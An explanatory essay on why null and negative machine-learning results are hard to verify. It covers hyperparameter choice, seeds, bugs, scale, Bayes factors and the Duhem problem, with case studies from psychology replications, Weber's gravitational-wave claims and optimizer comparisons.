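# Why null and negative experimental results are costly to verify

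## What a null result claims and what checking it involves

A null result is a finding that an experiment detected no effect, or no difference between two conditions. A negative result is a finding that a method failed at its intended purpose, or did worse than the alternative. A false null is a reported result of either kind when the effect does exist or the method can work. Machine learning experiments easily produce false nulls, and finding out whether a particular null is false can take more work than the original experiment.

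A researcher has a new method for training language models to refuse harmful requests. She trains a small model once with the new method and once in the ordinary way, then gives both models the same 200 harmful requests. The model trained with the new method refuses 142 and the other refuses 143, so she writes in her notes that the method does not work.

A run is one complete training and testing of a model. Her experiment compares two conditions, called arms. The arm with ordinary training is the baseline, the existing method that the new one has to beat. She copied her hyperparameters from the baseline. These are settings chosen before training that training itself does not adjust, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model's parameters. She also entered a seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, including the model's starting parameters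 and the order of the training examples. She kept the scale (the size of the model, the data and the training compute) small because she wanted an answer by the next morning.

Strictly, 142 against 143 is a null result, since she detected no difference, while "It does not work" is a negative result about the method. She inferred the second from the first in a single line of her notes, and checking that inference is most of a checker's work.

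### Four claims in one sentence

The researcher might mean any of four things, and each needs more evidence than the one above it:

1. This run failed.
2. This recipe fails, where the recipe is everything that defines the run apart from the seed: code, hyperparameters, data and scale.
3. No reasonable version of the method works.
4. The effect is absent, or too small to matter.

A researcher who claims "this run failed" needs only her log file and a working scoring script. "This recipe fails" covers every seed she might have picked, so she needs several runs per arm with everything else held fixed. "No reasonable version works" also covers recipes that nobody has tried. She would have to search over the hyperparameters, have someone review the code, and train larger models, and she could never quite finish, because people will disagree about which versions are reasonable. Even after a thorough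 search, her results might be too noisy to distinguish no gain from a modest one. To claim that the effect is absent or negligible, she must also specify the smallest effect of interest, meaning the smallest that would matter in practice, and gather enough data for an equivalence test to rule out anything larger.

*A Controlled, Internally Audited Negative Result* (Aliyev and Rustamov, 2026) reports an experiment that went through all of this. It tested a detector of deepfaked face videos that adds an analysis of image frequencies to a standard image network. The baseline was the standard network alone, which was a third of the detector's size. On heavily compressed video, the detector had an AUC of 92.24 and the baseline 95.90, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, with one run of each.

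This run clearly failed, and the recipe failed almost as clearly, since two further seeds of the new detector scored within 0.2 points of the first. But when Aliyev and Rustamov audited their own experiment, they found eight defects, four of which had put the new detector at a disadvantage. They rebuilt it with the baseline's training recipe and it scored 95.86, a tie with the baseline. A second repaired version scored 96.45, slightly ahead of the baseline but within the noise. The original deficit of 3.66 points had come from the recipe as a whole, so it would have been wrong to conclude that frequency analysis harms detection.

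Their final conclusion is only that there was "no detectable difference", which does not imply either of the two strongest claims on the list. Nobody had tuned the repaired versions separately, so better ones may exist. They also estimate that the experiment had less than an 80% chance of detecting a true difference smaller than about 1.5 to 1.7 points.

*Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI* (2026) states that a convincing negative result often takes stronger controls and more careful reasoning than a small positive improvement. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), which discusses how automated research systems should handle evidence, adds that a negative result is interpretable only if the experiment was sensitive enough to detect the predicted effect, and that inconclusive results should stay labelled as inconclusive. By that rule, the researcher should record the result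 as "inconclusive at this scale, one seed".

### What machine learning counts as a negative result, and why few appear in print

The field's own definition of a negative result is near the weak end of the list. Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that machine learning should publish more negative results. Their usual null hypothesis is that a proposed method does not predict significantly better than existing methods on a relevant set of problems, and they call any outcome that fails to reject it a negative result. This definition covers both ties and defeats, so it merges null results with negative ones. It also sets no minimum quality. The researcher's two overnight runs qualify, and an experiment too weak to reject anything would qualify every time. Karl and colleagues do not think such experiments deserve publication, but they see value in a negative result if the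 experiment was soundly designed and sensitive enough to give confident answers. Verifying a negative result is laborious because it requires checking both conditions.

They separate negative results about new methods, which fail to beat the state of the art, from negative results about established methods, which do worse than people expected. Results of the second kind have better standing, since a new method that fails has no audience already interested in it. Their example is a 1994 paper by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues on vanishing gradients, a training failure in recurrent neural networks. The paper led to a network design that avoids the problem.

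Karl and colleagues attribute the shortage mainly to reviewers using performance figures as a proxy for a paper's worth. Conferences ask reviewers to judge significance and novelty, which are hard to gauge, while anyone can read a performance figure off a table. Researchers therefore drop a method once it falls short of the state of the art. They also seldom reimplement and benchmark existing methods, since proposing a new one gives them much better odds of publication. One of the paper's suggested remedies is a two-phase review, in which reviewers first judge the idea and the experimental set-up without seeing any results.

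*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) collects figures on how strongly publication favors positive results. In psychology, 96% of 152 standard papers reported positive results, compared with 44% of 71 Registered Reports, a format in which the journal guarantees publication whatever the outcome. Authors may choose that format for riskier hypotheses, so publication bias may not explain the whole gap. A review of 82 articles on using machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow found that 93% claimed to beat traditional numerical methods, and that 79% of those claims rested on weak baselines.

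Some venues are dedicated to negative results. The I Can't Believe It's Not Better initiative invited negative results on language models for a workshop at ICLR 2026, a major machine learning conference. The Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP, in its seventh edition in 2026, asks for papers on things that many practitioners would think reasonable to try but that failed, with some explanation of why. Its papers can be at most four pages long, which is enough to show that a recipe fails but leaves little room to document a search across recipes.

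Because of the shortage, a checker usually lacks the evidence that would be easiest to get. If three other groups tried the researcher's method and gave up, she will probably never hear of it, and neither will anyone trying to decide whether to believe her.

### Four rival explanations for the same number

Even if the method works, the researcher could have got 142 against 143 for at least four reasons. She may have used poor settings, such as a learning rate that suits the baseline but is far too low for the new method, so that training ends before the method has changed the model much. The one seed she used may have hidden the gain by giving the new method an unlucky start or the baseline a lucky one. Her code may have a bug, such as one that silently switches the method off and leaves her comparing the baseline with itself. Or her model may be too small, or trained too briefly, to have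 the abilities the method builds on.

Karl and colleagues raise this worry as an objection to their own proposal, asking how anyone can know that a negative result did not come from untuned hyperparameters, the wrong type of problem or a faulty implementation. They answer that positive results have the same weakness, since a tiny improvement may depend on one lucky setting or a hand-picked dataset, and that the cure in both cases is careful experimental practice. This is right about honesty but less convincing about the work of checking, because one sound success shows that a method can work, while one sound failure does not rule out the untried versions. They also note one asymmetry, that people more often associate implementation errors with negative results and heavy tuning with positive ones.

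Who does the tuning also biases the comparison. Herrmann, Lange and colleagues (2024) observe in *Position Paper* that most comparisons of methods appear in papers introducing a new method, whose authors frequently know it much better than its competitors. This normally favors the new method. In the researcher's experiment, the bias favors the baseline, because she ran the new method with hyperparameters taken from the baseline. Aliyev and Rustamov acknowledge that their repaired detectors had the same disadvantage.

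Herrmann and colleagues recall the physicist Richard Feynman's rule that an experimenter should report every other cause that could explain the result, and how she ruled out the ones she eliminated. For a claim that something does not work, the causes to address are settings, chance, code and scale. If the report omits them, the result is what Lee calls ambiguous, meaning that nobody can tell whether the effect is truly absent or the experiment was flawed. Lee distinguishes ambiguous results from plain methodological failures and from null results of sound experiments. Much of the work of verification is determining which of those two an ambiguous result is.

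### Reading, rerunning and testing the conclusion

A colleague can check the researcher's claim in three different ways. He can read her report and code, rerun the code as it stands, or test whether her conclusion holds when the details of the experiment change.

The literature uses conflicting names for these activities, so it is safer to describe them in plain words. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) uses "reproducibility" for getting consistent results from the same data and code, and "replicability" for getting them in a new study with new data. Drummond (2009), in *Replicability is not Reproducibility*, uses the two words the other way round. Bouthillier, Laurent and Vincent (2019), in *Unreproducible Research is Reproducible*, use three terms: methods reproducibility, when the original code gives the same results again; results reproducibility,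 when a fresh implementation gives statistically similar values; and inferential reproducibility, when a different experimental set-up supports the same conclusion.

Rerunning a failed experiment unchanged is close to useless as a check on its null result. The rerun uses the same code, including any bug, and the same learning rate, model size and random seed. If the computing environment matches too, the colleague gets 142 and 143 again, and all four rival explanations are exactly as plausible as before. The National Academies make the general point that rerunning code with an undetected error can yield the same wrong answer. A rerun does catch a mistyped or invented number. Changing only the seed helps a little more because it tests whether chance could explain the result, but it doesn't test the settings, the code or the scale.

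Bouthillier and colleagues showed that a repeatable result can be weak evidence about which network is better. They trained ten image-classification networks on six datasets, with ten seeds for each combination. On simple datasets such as MNIST (handwritten digits), the ranking of the networks changed a great deal from seed to seed. Repeating the comparison with the same seed will produce the same winner every time, but changing the seed will often change the winner.

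Drummond concluded for reasons like these that exact reruns are hardly worth having and that demanding everyone's code would waste effort. "Reproducibility requires changes; replicability avoids them", he wrote, and he argued that the more a second experiment differs from the first, the more it can prove. He is right about reruns, but Karl and colleagues have the better case on code, at least for negative results. They want an open and readable codebase, above all when a failure is surprising, because others need to read the code to see that poor implementation did not cause the failure.

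In Aliyev and Rustamov's audit, reading turned up defects but couldn't show which of them mattered. They first used the stored predictions to recompute every score they had quoted, and all of them matched exactly. A checker who stopped there would have passed the experiment. They found the eight defects by going through the training set-up, the code and the run logs. One looked serious because an auxiliary term in the training objective was 40 to 120 times as large as the main one when compressed video first entered training. But when they later put the old auxiliary weights back into the repaired recipe, in a single run, the score moved by 0.10 points, well within the noise.

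They had to train models for that. They ran three repaired arms with three seeds each, then five runs that each undid one change to the recipe, then two more seeds for the only change that had shown a clear effect. In total, they used sixteen training runs to check a comparison that had consisted of two. The change with the clear effect was to the learning rate of the pretrained image network inside the detector, which the original recipe had set at a twentieth of the baseline's value. Restoring the old value lowered performance by 4.07 points in the first run and by an average of 3.06 in the two later runs.

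## Why a failed run usually says less than a successful one

Suppose the researcher's method had worked, and the model she trained with it had refused 190 of the 200 harmful requests instead of 142. A skeptical colleague could load that model, send it the same requests and count the refusals. If he also got 190 and found no fault in the test, he would have to accept that at least one version of the method works, even if every other version fails.

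A researcher can show a colleague that a method works by giving him a trained model to load, but she has nothing comparable to show that it doesn't work. If he tries a hundred learning rates and they all fail, he still won't know whether another would work, while a single success would prove her wrong.

One sound success shows that some version of a method works, but showing that no version works means ruling out all of them. This is consistent with Karl Popper's point that one contrary observation can refute a theory that no number of successes could prove, because he meant theories about all cases. One black swan, for example, refutes "all swans are white". The claim that a method can work is only about some case, so a failed run does not settle it.

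### Duhem and the blame for a failed prediction

A single failure is even weaker evidence, because it may have nothing to do with the method. The French physicist and philosopher Duhem gave the classic explanation in the early 1900s, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*. He pointed out that a physicist never tests a hypothesis alone, because deriving a prediction from it requires many other assumptions, including the theories behind his instruments. If the prediction fails, he learns that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but not which.

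The researcher's experiment has the same form:

1. If the method works, the settings suit it, the seed is not unlucky, the code is correct and the model is large enough, then the new model will refuse more requests.
2. The new model did not refuse more requests.
3. So the method does not work, or the settings do not suit it, or the seed was unlucky, or the code has a bug, or the model is too small.

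In her notes she wrote down only the first part of line 3. Duhem allowed that a physicist may still blame the hypothesis, but the physicist then assumes everything else is correct, and his conclusion is only as strong as his confidence in that assumption.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* compares two cases from astronomy in which a failed prediction did not by itself show whether the theory or another assumption was wrong. Uranus did not follow the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers blamed the assumption that the solar system had only seven planets, calculated where an eighth would have to be, and found Neptune in 1846. Mercury's orbit also departed from the prediction, so they proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the sun. But Vulcan does not exist. Newton's theory was at fault this time, and the anomaly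 had no satisfactory explanation until Einstein's general relativity.

Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to diagnose a patient without dissecting him, whereas a watchmaker can take a stopped watch apart and inspect each wheel. Machine learning is closer to watchmaking. A researcher can change only the seed or read her code line by line, and Aliyev and Rustamov undid the changes to their recipe one at a time. But each of these checks takes time or training runs.

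### How far a single result should move a belief

Few people wait for proof before they drop a method, so they need to know how much a failure should lower their confidence in it. The Bayes factor measures this by dividing the probability of a result under one hypothesis by its probability under another. Multiplying the prior odds of the first hypothesis against the second by the Bayes factor gives the odds after seeing the result.

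Two error rates determine it. Let e be the chance that a run fails although the method works, and f the chance that a run succeeds although the method does not. If the method does not work, a run fails with probability 1 − f. If the method works, a run fails with probability e. Dividing the first by the second gives the Bayes factor for a failure, and the same reasoning gives the one for a success:

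- a failure favors "does not work" by (1 − f) / e
- a success favors "works" by (1 − e) / f

Suppose e = 0.5, an illustrative guess for a quick experiment, and f = 0.05, the rate of false alarms that a conventional significance test allows. A failure then has a Bayes factor of 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9, and a success has one of 0.5 / 0.05 = 10. Someone who started at even odds should be 66% sure after one failure that the method does not work (1.9 / 2.9), but 91% sure after one success that it works (10 / 11).

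Four modest risks are enough to produce an e of 0.5. Suppose that poor settings, an unlucky seed, a bug and insufficient scale each independently have a 16% chance of making a run of a working method fail. The run avoids all four with probability 0.84⁴, or about 0.5. The table shows what a checker gains by eliminating these risks.

| Risks that remain | e | Bayes factor of a failure | Belief that the method does not work, from even odds |
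|---|---|---|---|
| Four of 16% | 0.50 | 1.9 | 66% |
| Three of 16% | 0.41 | 2.3 | 70% |
| Two of 16% | 0.29 | 3.2 | 76% |
| One of 16% | 0.16 | 5.9 | 86% |
| Four of 2.5% | 0.10 | 9.9 | 91% |

If the researcher could prove that her code was perfect, she would gain four percentage points. Removing the first risks helps least, because the others can still make the run fail. Even with three of the four risks eliminated, a failed run counts for less than one ordinary success. For it to count about as much, each of the four risks has to fall to around 2.5%.

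The formulas also imply that a failure is stronger evidence than a success exactly when f is larger than e, provided a working method is more likely to succeed than a useless one. Failures are usually the weaker evidence because significance tests are a standard guard against false alarms due to chance, while experimenters have no equally standard guard against the many ways of missing an effect.

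### Successes that are as hard to check

Sometimes f is large, for instance because of data leakage, where information about the test examples gets into the training data and a model can score well by remembering answers. If the researcher's 200 test requests had been among her training examples, her model might have refused nearly all of them without having learned anything about harmful requests in general. Suppose that leaks and similar flaws raise f to 0.5 while e is only 0.05. The two Bayes factors then swap, to 1.9 for a success and 10 for a failure.

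Being free to choose the tests also raises f. Herrmann and colleagues describe a comparison of methods for predicting survival times in which almost any method, including a simple baseline, could take almost any rank depending on the datasets, the performance measure and how the scores were combined. A researcher who makes these choices after seeing the scores has a good chance of finding a combination in which their method wins.

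The most familiar positive claim in machine learning, "our method beats the baseline", contains a hidden negative one. It means that the new method, with some choice of settings, scores higher than the baseline does with any reasonable settings. One good run is enough to establish the new method's score, but confirming that no reasonable baseline settings do as well is just as laborious as confirming that a new method does not work. Researchers do get the baseline part wrong. Herrmann and colleagues cite a finding that standard LSTMs, an older type of network for text and other sequences, outperformed more recent models once properly regularized.

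To show that a new method does not beat the baseline, a researcher needs one well-tuned baseline and an exhaustive search through the new method's settings. Showing that it does beat the baseline requires an exhaustive search through the baseline's settings instead. The asymmetry between positive and negative results is therefore weaker for claims that a method is better than another than for claims that it works at all.

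A claim is hard to check when it covers all cases, and whether it is good or bad news for the method matters much less. The unqualified claim "This method makes language models refuse harmful requests" is good news, but it covers every model and every request, so no test set could establish it. "This method does not always help" is bad news, and one failure in a sound experiment establishes it. *The worst of both worlds*, by Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues, compares how psychology and machine learning go wrong. It argues that researchers in both fields imply that their findings hold beyond the data and set-up they studied, and that such claims are often difficult to refute because the researchers leave key parts of the procedure unspecified. In practice, an author whose general claim is challenged can fall back on the case they tested, and one case where a method worked is much more interesting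 than one failed run.

### Mitchell's case against failed replications

Psychologists argued bitterly about this in the 2010s, when large projects repeated published experiments with new participants and often failed to find the reported effects. Mitchell (2014), a Harvard psychologist, argued in *On the evidentiary emptiness of failed replications* that these failures have no meaningful scientific value. He wrote that so many practical mistakes can ruin an experiment that the most likely explanation for any failed replication will always be a mistake by the replicator. As evidence, he described his own mistakes, such as once running an analysis on a dozen copies of the same brain images instead of using different data for each subject.

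Replicators answered that they had followed the published method closely, so any fault must lie in the method or the finding. Mitchell replied that he also follows his favorite cookbook closely, but the food never looks like the photographs. Written methods leave out skills that competent people share. For example, Mitchell's lab pleads with subjects not to sneeze or wiggle a foot in the scanner, but never mentions this in its papers.

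He also argued that positive evidence is worth infinitely more than negative evidence, just as one black swan in Australia outweighed all the white swans Europeans had seen before. In his view, anyone who doubts a reported effect must supply positive evidence of another kind, such as an error in the original study that explains the reported result. He thought journals should not, as a rule, publish null results, even when the experimenters had registered their plans in advance.

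Mitchell's position amounts to setting f at zero and e close to 1. If f is zero, a success has an infinite Bayes factor. As e approaches 1, so does the Bayes factor of a failure, and a Bayes factor of 1 is no evidence at all. Mitchell had good reason to think that e is often high. Esarey (2014), in *What does a failed replication really mean?*, rejects his central claim but grants that there is some truth in it.

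But f is not zero, as Mitchell concedes later in the same essay. He calls his field's standards woefully low and says that researchers with enough flexibility in collecting and analyzing data can produce any result, even a patently false one. A positive finding from such a field is much harder to check than a black swan, which anyone can go and look at. The reply *Jason Mitchell's essay* (2014) makes the usual Bayesian objection that a failed replication should always shift the estimate of an effect somewhat, by an amount that depends on how likely errors are in both studies.

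One of Mitchell's examples shows a deeper difficulty, which is that calling a null result a false negative can mean assuming the effect is real. Two teams followed the same method to test whether Asian women do better on mathematics tests after being reminded of their Asian identity than after being reminded that they are female. One team found the effect and the other did not. Mitchell counted the second result as a replicator's false negative on the grounds that the effect is known to be reliable, but the two teams were trying to find out whether it is.

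### The experimenters' regress and Weber's gravitational waves

The sociologist Collins calls this circle the experimenters' regress. As he restates it in *Gravitational waves and scientific realism* (2018), experimenting depends on tacit skill, so the only reliable way to tell whether someone did an experiment properly is to see whether it gave the right result. When scientists disagree about what the right result is, they have no agreed test of competence, and the argument can go on forever.

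Collins's main case was Joseph Weber, who claimed to have detected gravitational waves, faint ripples in space that reach the earth from violent cosmic events. Six other experiments found none. Weber or a supporter could always answer that the other teams had not built or run their detectors well enough. In Collins's account, the negative results alone were not enough to defeat Weber's claims. Certain scientists also had to work hard to get everyone to agree on which experiments were competent.

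The philosopher Allan Franklin thinks that the physicists had better grounds than that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) lists them:

- The critics exchanged data and analysis programs and confirmed one another's results.
- They suspected that their own method of analysis might be hiding the waves, so they reanalyzed their data with the method Weber preferred, and still found nothing.
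- They fed pulses of known energy into their detectors and found them, a check now called a positive control. Weber's method of analysis missed such pulses.
- Weber admitted a programming error that had produced spurious coincidences between his two detectors. He had also reported coincidences between recordings that were in fact made four hours apart.

Collins (1985), in *Changing Order*, argues that the pulses need not have ended the argument, because Weber could have held out longer by disputing whether an artificial pulse resembles a gravitational wave. He also denies having called the critics irrational or replication impossible. The two men therefore disagree less than they seem to. As Duhem had shown, a determined person can always find another assumption to doubt, but some of those doubts are much less plausible than others, and the critics had dealt with the plausible ones.

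The two error rates help explain why the physicists' checks mattered so much. If each of the six failures had a Bayes factor of 1.9 and their faults were independent, their combined Bayes factor would be about 47, enough to move even odds to 98%. If all six groups shared the same fault, such as an analysis that could not register the waves, six failures would be no stronger evidence than one. The critics removed the most obvious shared fault when they tried Weber's own analysis. They also met Mitchell's demand for a positive explanation of the original report, since the programming error had generated some of the coincidences. By then e was low for the critics and f was high for Weber, so it was right to give the failures more weight than his report.

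Physicists finally detected gravitational waves in September 2015. Collins observes that from then on they could judge an experiment's competence by its outcome, because the mainstream of the field accepted the result. Machine learning researchers seldom have to wait that long, since they can often plant an effect of known size in an experiment and check whether they detect it.

### Repeating ten failures with better protocols

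If replicators' mistakes explain most failed replications, correcting those mistakes should bring many of the effects back. *Many Labs 5* (Ebersole, Mathur and colleagues, 2020) tested a version of this idea, starting from an earlier project, the Reproducibility Project: Psychology, which had replicated only 36 of 97 published findings. In eleven of the project's replications, the replicators had not resolved concerns that the original researchers raised about the design in advance. Only one of those eleven succeeded, and critics of the project blamed the unresolved concerns.

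Ebersole and colleagues took ten of the eleven and revised the designs to meet the objections. They put the new protocols through formal peer review before collecting any data, often with the original researchers as reviewers. Some changes were very specific. In one study of small children, they replaced caterpillars with frogs as the comparison animals, used a larger screen and tested only three-year-olds. In another, they recruited undergraduates at elite universities instead of online workers, whom the original researchers thought too likely to be distracted.

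Several laboratories then ran each study, using the old protocol, the revised one or both. The old protocol served as the control. If the effects had appeared under both protocols, the earlier failures would probably have come from small samples. If the effects had appeared only under the revised protocol, the failures would probably have come from bad design. The effect sizes below are correlations (r), where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

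| Version of the ten studies | Median participants per study | Median effect size (r) | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original studies | 76 | 0.37 | 10 of 10 |
| First replications | 85.5 | 0.11 | 1 of 10 |
| Old protocol, repeated | 562.5 | 0.04 | 0 of 10 |
| Revised protocol | 629.5 | 0.05 | 2 of 10 |

Expert revision raised the average effect by 0.002 or 0.014, depending on the analysis, and the confidence intervals ruled out an average gain of more than about 0.05. When Ebersole and colleagues pooled the new data with the original studies and the first replications, four of the ten effects were statistically significant, but none was larger than 0.15, compared with 0.19 for the smallest original effect.

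This is strong evidence that these ten replications did not fail because of design faults experts could identify, but weaker evidence about failed replications in general. The ten studies were not a representative sample, and the original authors' objections may have singled out unusually fragile effects. Ebersole and colleagues also leave open the possibility that the reviewers did not know what makes the effects appear, and the simpler one that some of the effects never existed, in which case no protocol could have recovered them.

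Outside researchers could not predict which studies would succeed either. In a prediction market held before the results came in, 31 of them gave both versions of the protocols about a 30% chance of success on average, and their prices had almost no correlation with the results.

The first replications of these ten findings used 1,030 participants in total. Ebersole and colleagues needed 13,955, more than thirteen times as many, at 59 sites to find out whether bad design or small samples had caused the failures. Ten protocols also had to be revised and reviewed. They found that the repairs made almost no difference, whereas Aliyev and Rustamov's repairs had made their detector perform as well as the baseline.

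## Poorly chosen hyperparameters

Changing a learning rate was the only repair that clearly improved Aliyev and Rustamov's deepfake detector. A poorly chosen learning rate may also explain why the researcher's new method failed to improve refusals.

### How a workable method fails

Training changes a model's parameters in many small steps. At each step, the program computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss (the error that training is meant to reduce) rises fastest, and moves the parameters the opposite way by the gradient times the learning rate. *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) restates the classical account of how a poorly chosen rate hurts training. If the rate is too high, each step overshoots the low point, and if it is too low, the model barely improves. The best rate is roughly inversely proportional to the curvature of the loss, which is how quickly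 its slope changes as the parameters move.

A toy model with one parameter, θ, makes this concrete. Let the loss be ½cθ², where c is the curvature, so that the lowest point is at θ = 0. The gradient is cθ, and a step at learning rate η multiplies θ by (1 − ηc). Suppose the baseline has c = 1 and someone has tuned its rate to η = 1. It then reaches the lowest point in a single step. Now run two new methods at the same rate:

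- If the new method has c = 10, each step multiplies θ by −9, and training blows up.
- If the new method has c = 0.01, each step multiplies θ by 0.99, and after 100 steps 37% of the distance remains.

The rate is the only thing wrong with either method. The first would also have finished in one step at a rate of 0.1, and the second at a rate of 100.

If the learning rate is so high that training diverges, the failure is hard to miss, and most people would lower the rate and try again. A rate that is too low is more likely to mislead someone checking the result, because the training log looks normal even though the model barely changes. Refusal counts before and after training can then be nearly identical, such as 142 and 143.

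Related methods can need very different learning rates. Lee and colleagues studied LoRA and nine newer variants. LoRA adapts a language model efficiently by training small added matrices while the original weights stay frozen. Three of the variants had a much higher maximum curvature than plain LoRA and needed lower learning rates. For one of these, PiSSA, the best rate differed from plain LoRA's by a factor of ten.

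### Why copied settings favor the baseline

People chose the baseline's hyperparameters because the baseline did well with them. A researcher who reuses them for a new method runs the baseline close to its best and the new method with settings that nobody chose for it. The comparison looks fair because both methods use the same settings.

Much of the evidence on this comes from comparisons of optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into changes to the parameters. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) separately tuned AdamW, the standard optimizer for language models, and ten others. All of them use weight decay, a hyperparameter that shrinks the parameters slightly at every step. Its best value was about 0.1 for AdamW, about 0.6 for the conceptually similar Lion, and about 0.5 for Kron. Kron needed that value to beat AdamW, so a researcher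 who used the conventional 0.1 would have wrongly reported that Kron brings no gain.

Searching the same hyperparameter ranges for both methods does not solve the problem either. *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* (Choi, Shallue et al., 2019) points out that this assumes hyperparameters with the same name should take similar values. They may not even have the same units. Someone therefore has to work out a separate search space for each method.

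### How many settings a search has to try

Suppose a method works in a share p of its search space, which is all the combinations of settings the researcher is willing to try. A random trial misses that share with probability 1 − p, so n independent trials all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This is a special case of a formula that *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) uses for the best score in a random search. The probability that the best of n scores is at most v is the probability that one score is at most v, raised to the power n.

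If a method works in a fraction p of the hyperparameter space, the chance that n random trials all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Excluding p = 5% at 95% confidence takes 59 failed trials, enough to bring 0.95ⁿ below 0.05. Excluding p = 1% takes 299. The rule of three gives nearly the same answers by approximating p as 3/n. It follows from setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms, which gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, or about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. After 30 failures and no success, the method may still work in up to about 10% of the space, and after 300 failures in up to about 1%.

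The shortcut is inaccurate for very small n, but the exact formula still applies. With n = 1, it gives an upper bound on p of 95%. At the usual confidence level, the researcher's single overnight run is therefore compatible with a method that works at 19 out of 20 settings.

In the earlier Bayes factor calculation, a failed run counted for about as much as an ordinary success once each of the four risks was down to around 2.5%. If a method works in 5% of the hyperparameter space, it takes 72 trials to reduce the risk of having missed the good settings to around 2.5%.

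The share p can be very small when several hyperparameters have to be right at once. The table assumes that each has to lie within the correct fifth of its range.

| Hyperparameters that have to be right | Share of the space that works | Random trials to exclude it at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 14 |
| 2 | 4% | 74 |
| 3 | 0.8% | 373 |
| 6 | 0.0064% | 46,807 |

The last row is plausible. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, tuned six hyperparameters of a language model. In a neighborhood of the best setting covering about 15–25% of each hyperparameter's range, the vast majority of settings did nearly as well as the best one, but results got worse quickly when they widened the ranges further. A grid with five values per hyperparameter would need 5⁶ = 15,625 trials (the paper gives nearly 8,000, a miscalculation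 as 6⁵). They needed only about 1,500 because their tuning program chose each new setting based on earlier results. This saves a lot of computing, but the trials are not independent, so (1 − p)ⁿ no longer applies and a failed search gives no simple confidence level.

The arithmetic also depends on which region the researcher searches and how she draws trials from it. The share p refers only to the space she searched, so if the working settings lie outside it, p is zero and every trial will fail. Suppose a method works at learning rates between 0.0001 and 0.001, and she searches from 0.000001 to 1. If she draws evenly on a logarithmic scale, the working range is a sixth of the space and 17 trials suffice. If she draws evenly on a linear scale, it is less than a thousandth of the space and she needs more than 3,300 trials.

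The other assumption is that one run at a working setting is enough to show that it works. If chance hides the gain half the time, the effective share of working settings is p/2, and ruling out p = 5% takes 119 trials instead of 59. Chance can also make a mediocre setting look good, so the best setting needs to be rerun on new seeds.

### A careful search that missed the right region

In *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning*, Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017) reported an influential negative result about adaptive optimizers such as Adam. The simplest optimizer, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), computes the gradient on a small random batch of examples and multiplies it by the learning rate to get the step. Adaptive optimizers also rescale each parameter's step according to the size of its recent gradients. Wilson and colleagues found that models trained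 with adaptive optimizers did worse on new data than models trained with SGD, even when they fitted the training data equally well or better. They suggested that practitioners reconsider using adaptive optimizers.

Their careful experiments compared five optimizers on four tasks, with five runs from different random starting points and the same amount of tuning for every optimizer. They tried five learning rates, extended the range whenever the best one was at its edge, and tuned how the rate fell during training. They left the remaining hyperparameters at their defaults, explaining that a grid search over all of them would be infeasible even with industrial resources.

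Choi and colleagues concluded that this protocol tuned too few hyperparameters. An important one it left at its default was Adam's ε. Adam changes each parameter by the learning rate times m / (√v + ε), where m is a running average of recent gradients and v is a running average of their squares. The constant ε prevents division by zero, and people usually leave it at 10⁻⁸. But if ε is very large, √v hardly matters, and Adam divides every parameter's step by nearly the same number. With a higher learning rate to cancel out that number, Adam behaves like SGD with momentum, a non-adaptive method whose steps build on earlier ones. So Adam with ideal settings can never do worse than SGD with momentum.

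They then used the original code to train VGG, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. When they tuned only the learning rate, as in the original search, they reproduced the original result that Adam did worse. When they also tuned momentum and ε by random search, all four optimizers they tested reached nearly the same test error, which overturned the original negative claim. In their own training set-up, tuning the learning rate schedule alone removed the difference. When they trained a language model, Adam needed 60% as many steps as momentum to reach the target error.

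Across four tasks, the best values of ε spanned ten orders of magnitude. The best result on ImageNet, a large image dataset, came from NAdam, a variant of Adam, with ε = 9,475. A researcher who treated ε as a safeguard against division by zero would not have tried a value that large.

Choi and colleagues allowed between 10 and 100 trials per optimizer, depending on the task, and noticed afterwards that fewer than 20 would often have been enough. That figure excludes the preliminary searches they used to choose the hyperparameter search space. They sometimes chose the space badly and had to start again, and they say the effort of choosing one is not easy to quantify.

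Wilson and colleagues correctly found that Adam loses on the CIFAR-10 task under their tuning protocol. Their mistake was to generalize from that protocol to adaptive methods as a whole. Choi and colleagues suggest treating Adam with a fixed ε and Adam with a tuned ε as two different optimizers, in which case the two papers no longer contradict each other.

### How the search space can decide the conclusion

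In *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021) repeated the CIFAR-10 comparison with two search spaces to show that the conclusion can depend on which one is used. They would have concluded that non-adaptive optimizers beat Adam if they had searched only over learning rates, but not when they searched over ε as well. Significance tests would not have warned them, because error bars cover chance variation between runs but not the choice of search space.

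One proposed defense starts by imagining a demon that wants to mislead a researcher and has a computing budget t. Within that budget, it can run any searches, choose their search spaces and seeds, and show her only the results it chooses. Her way of drawing conclusions is deceptive if the demon could lead her to conclude that SGD beats Adam but could also have led her to the opposite conclusion. A safe rule is to accept a conclusion only if the results support it and no demon with budget t could have produced results that support its negation.

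Cooper and colleagues propose a "defended" random search because that condition is hard to check directly. The researcher runs R groups of K random trials, draws a conclusion from each group, and accepts it only if all R groups agree. They prove that this rule withstands a demon with budget t if R is at least √(t·e^(γK)/K). Here γ limits how far reasonable people may disagree about the search space, so no setting may be more than e^γ times as likely under one permitted search as under another.

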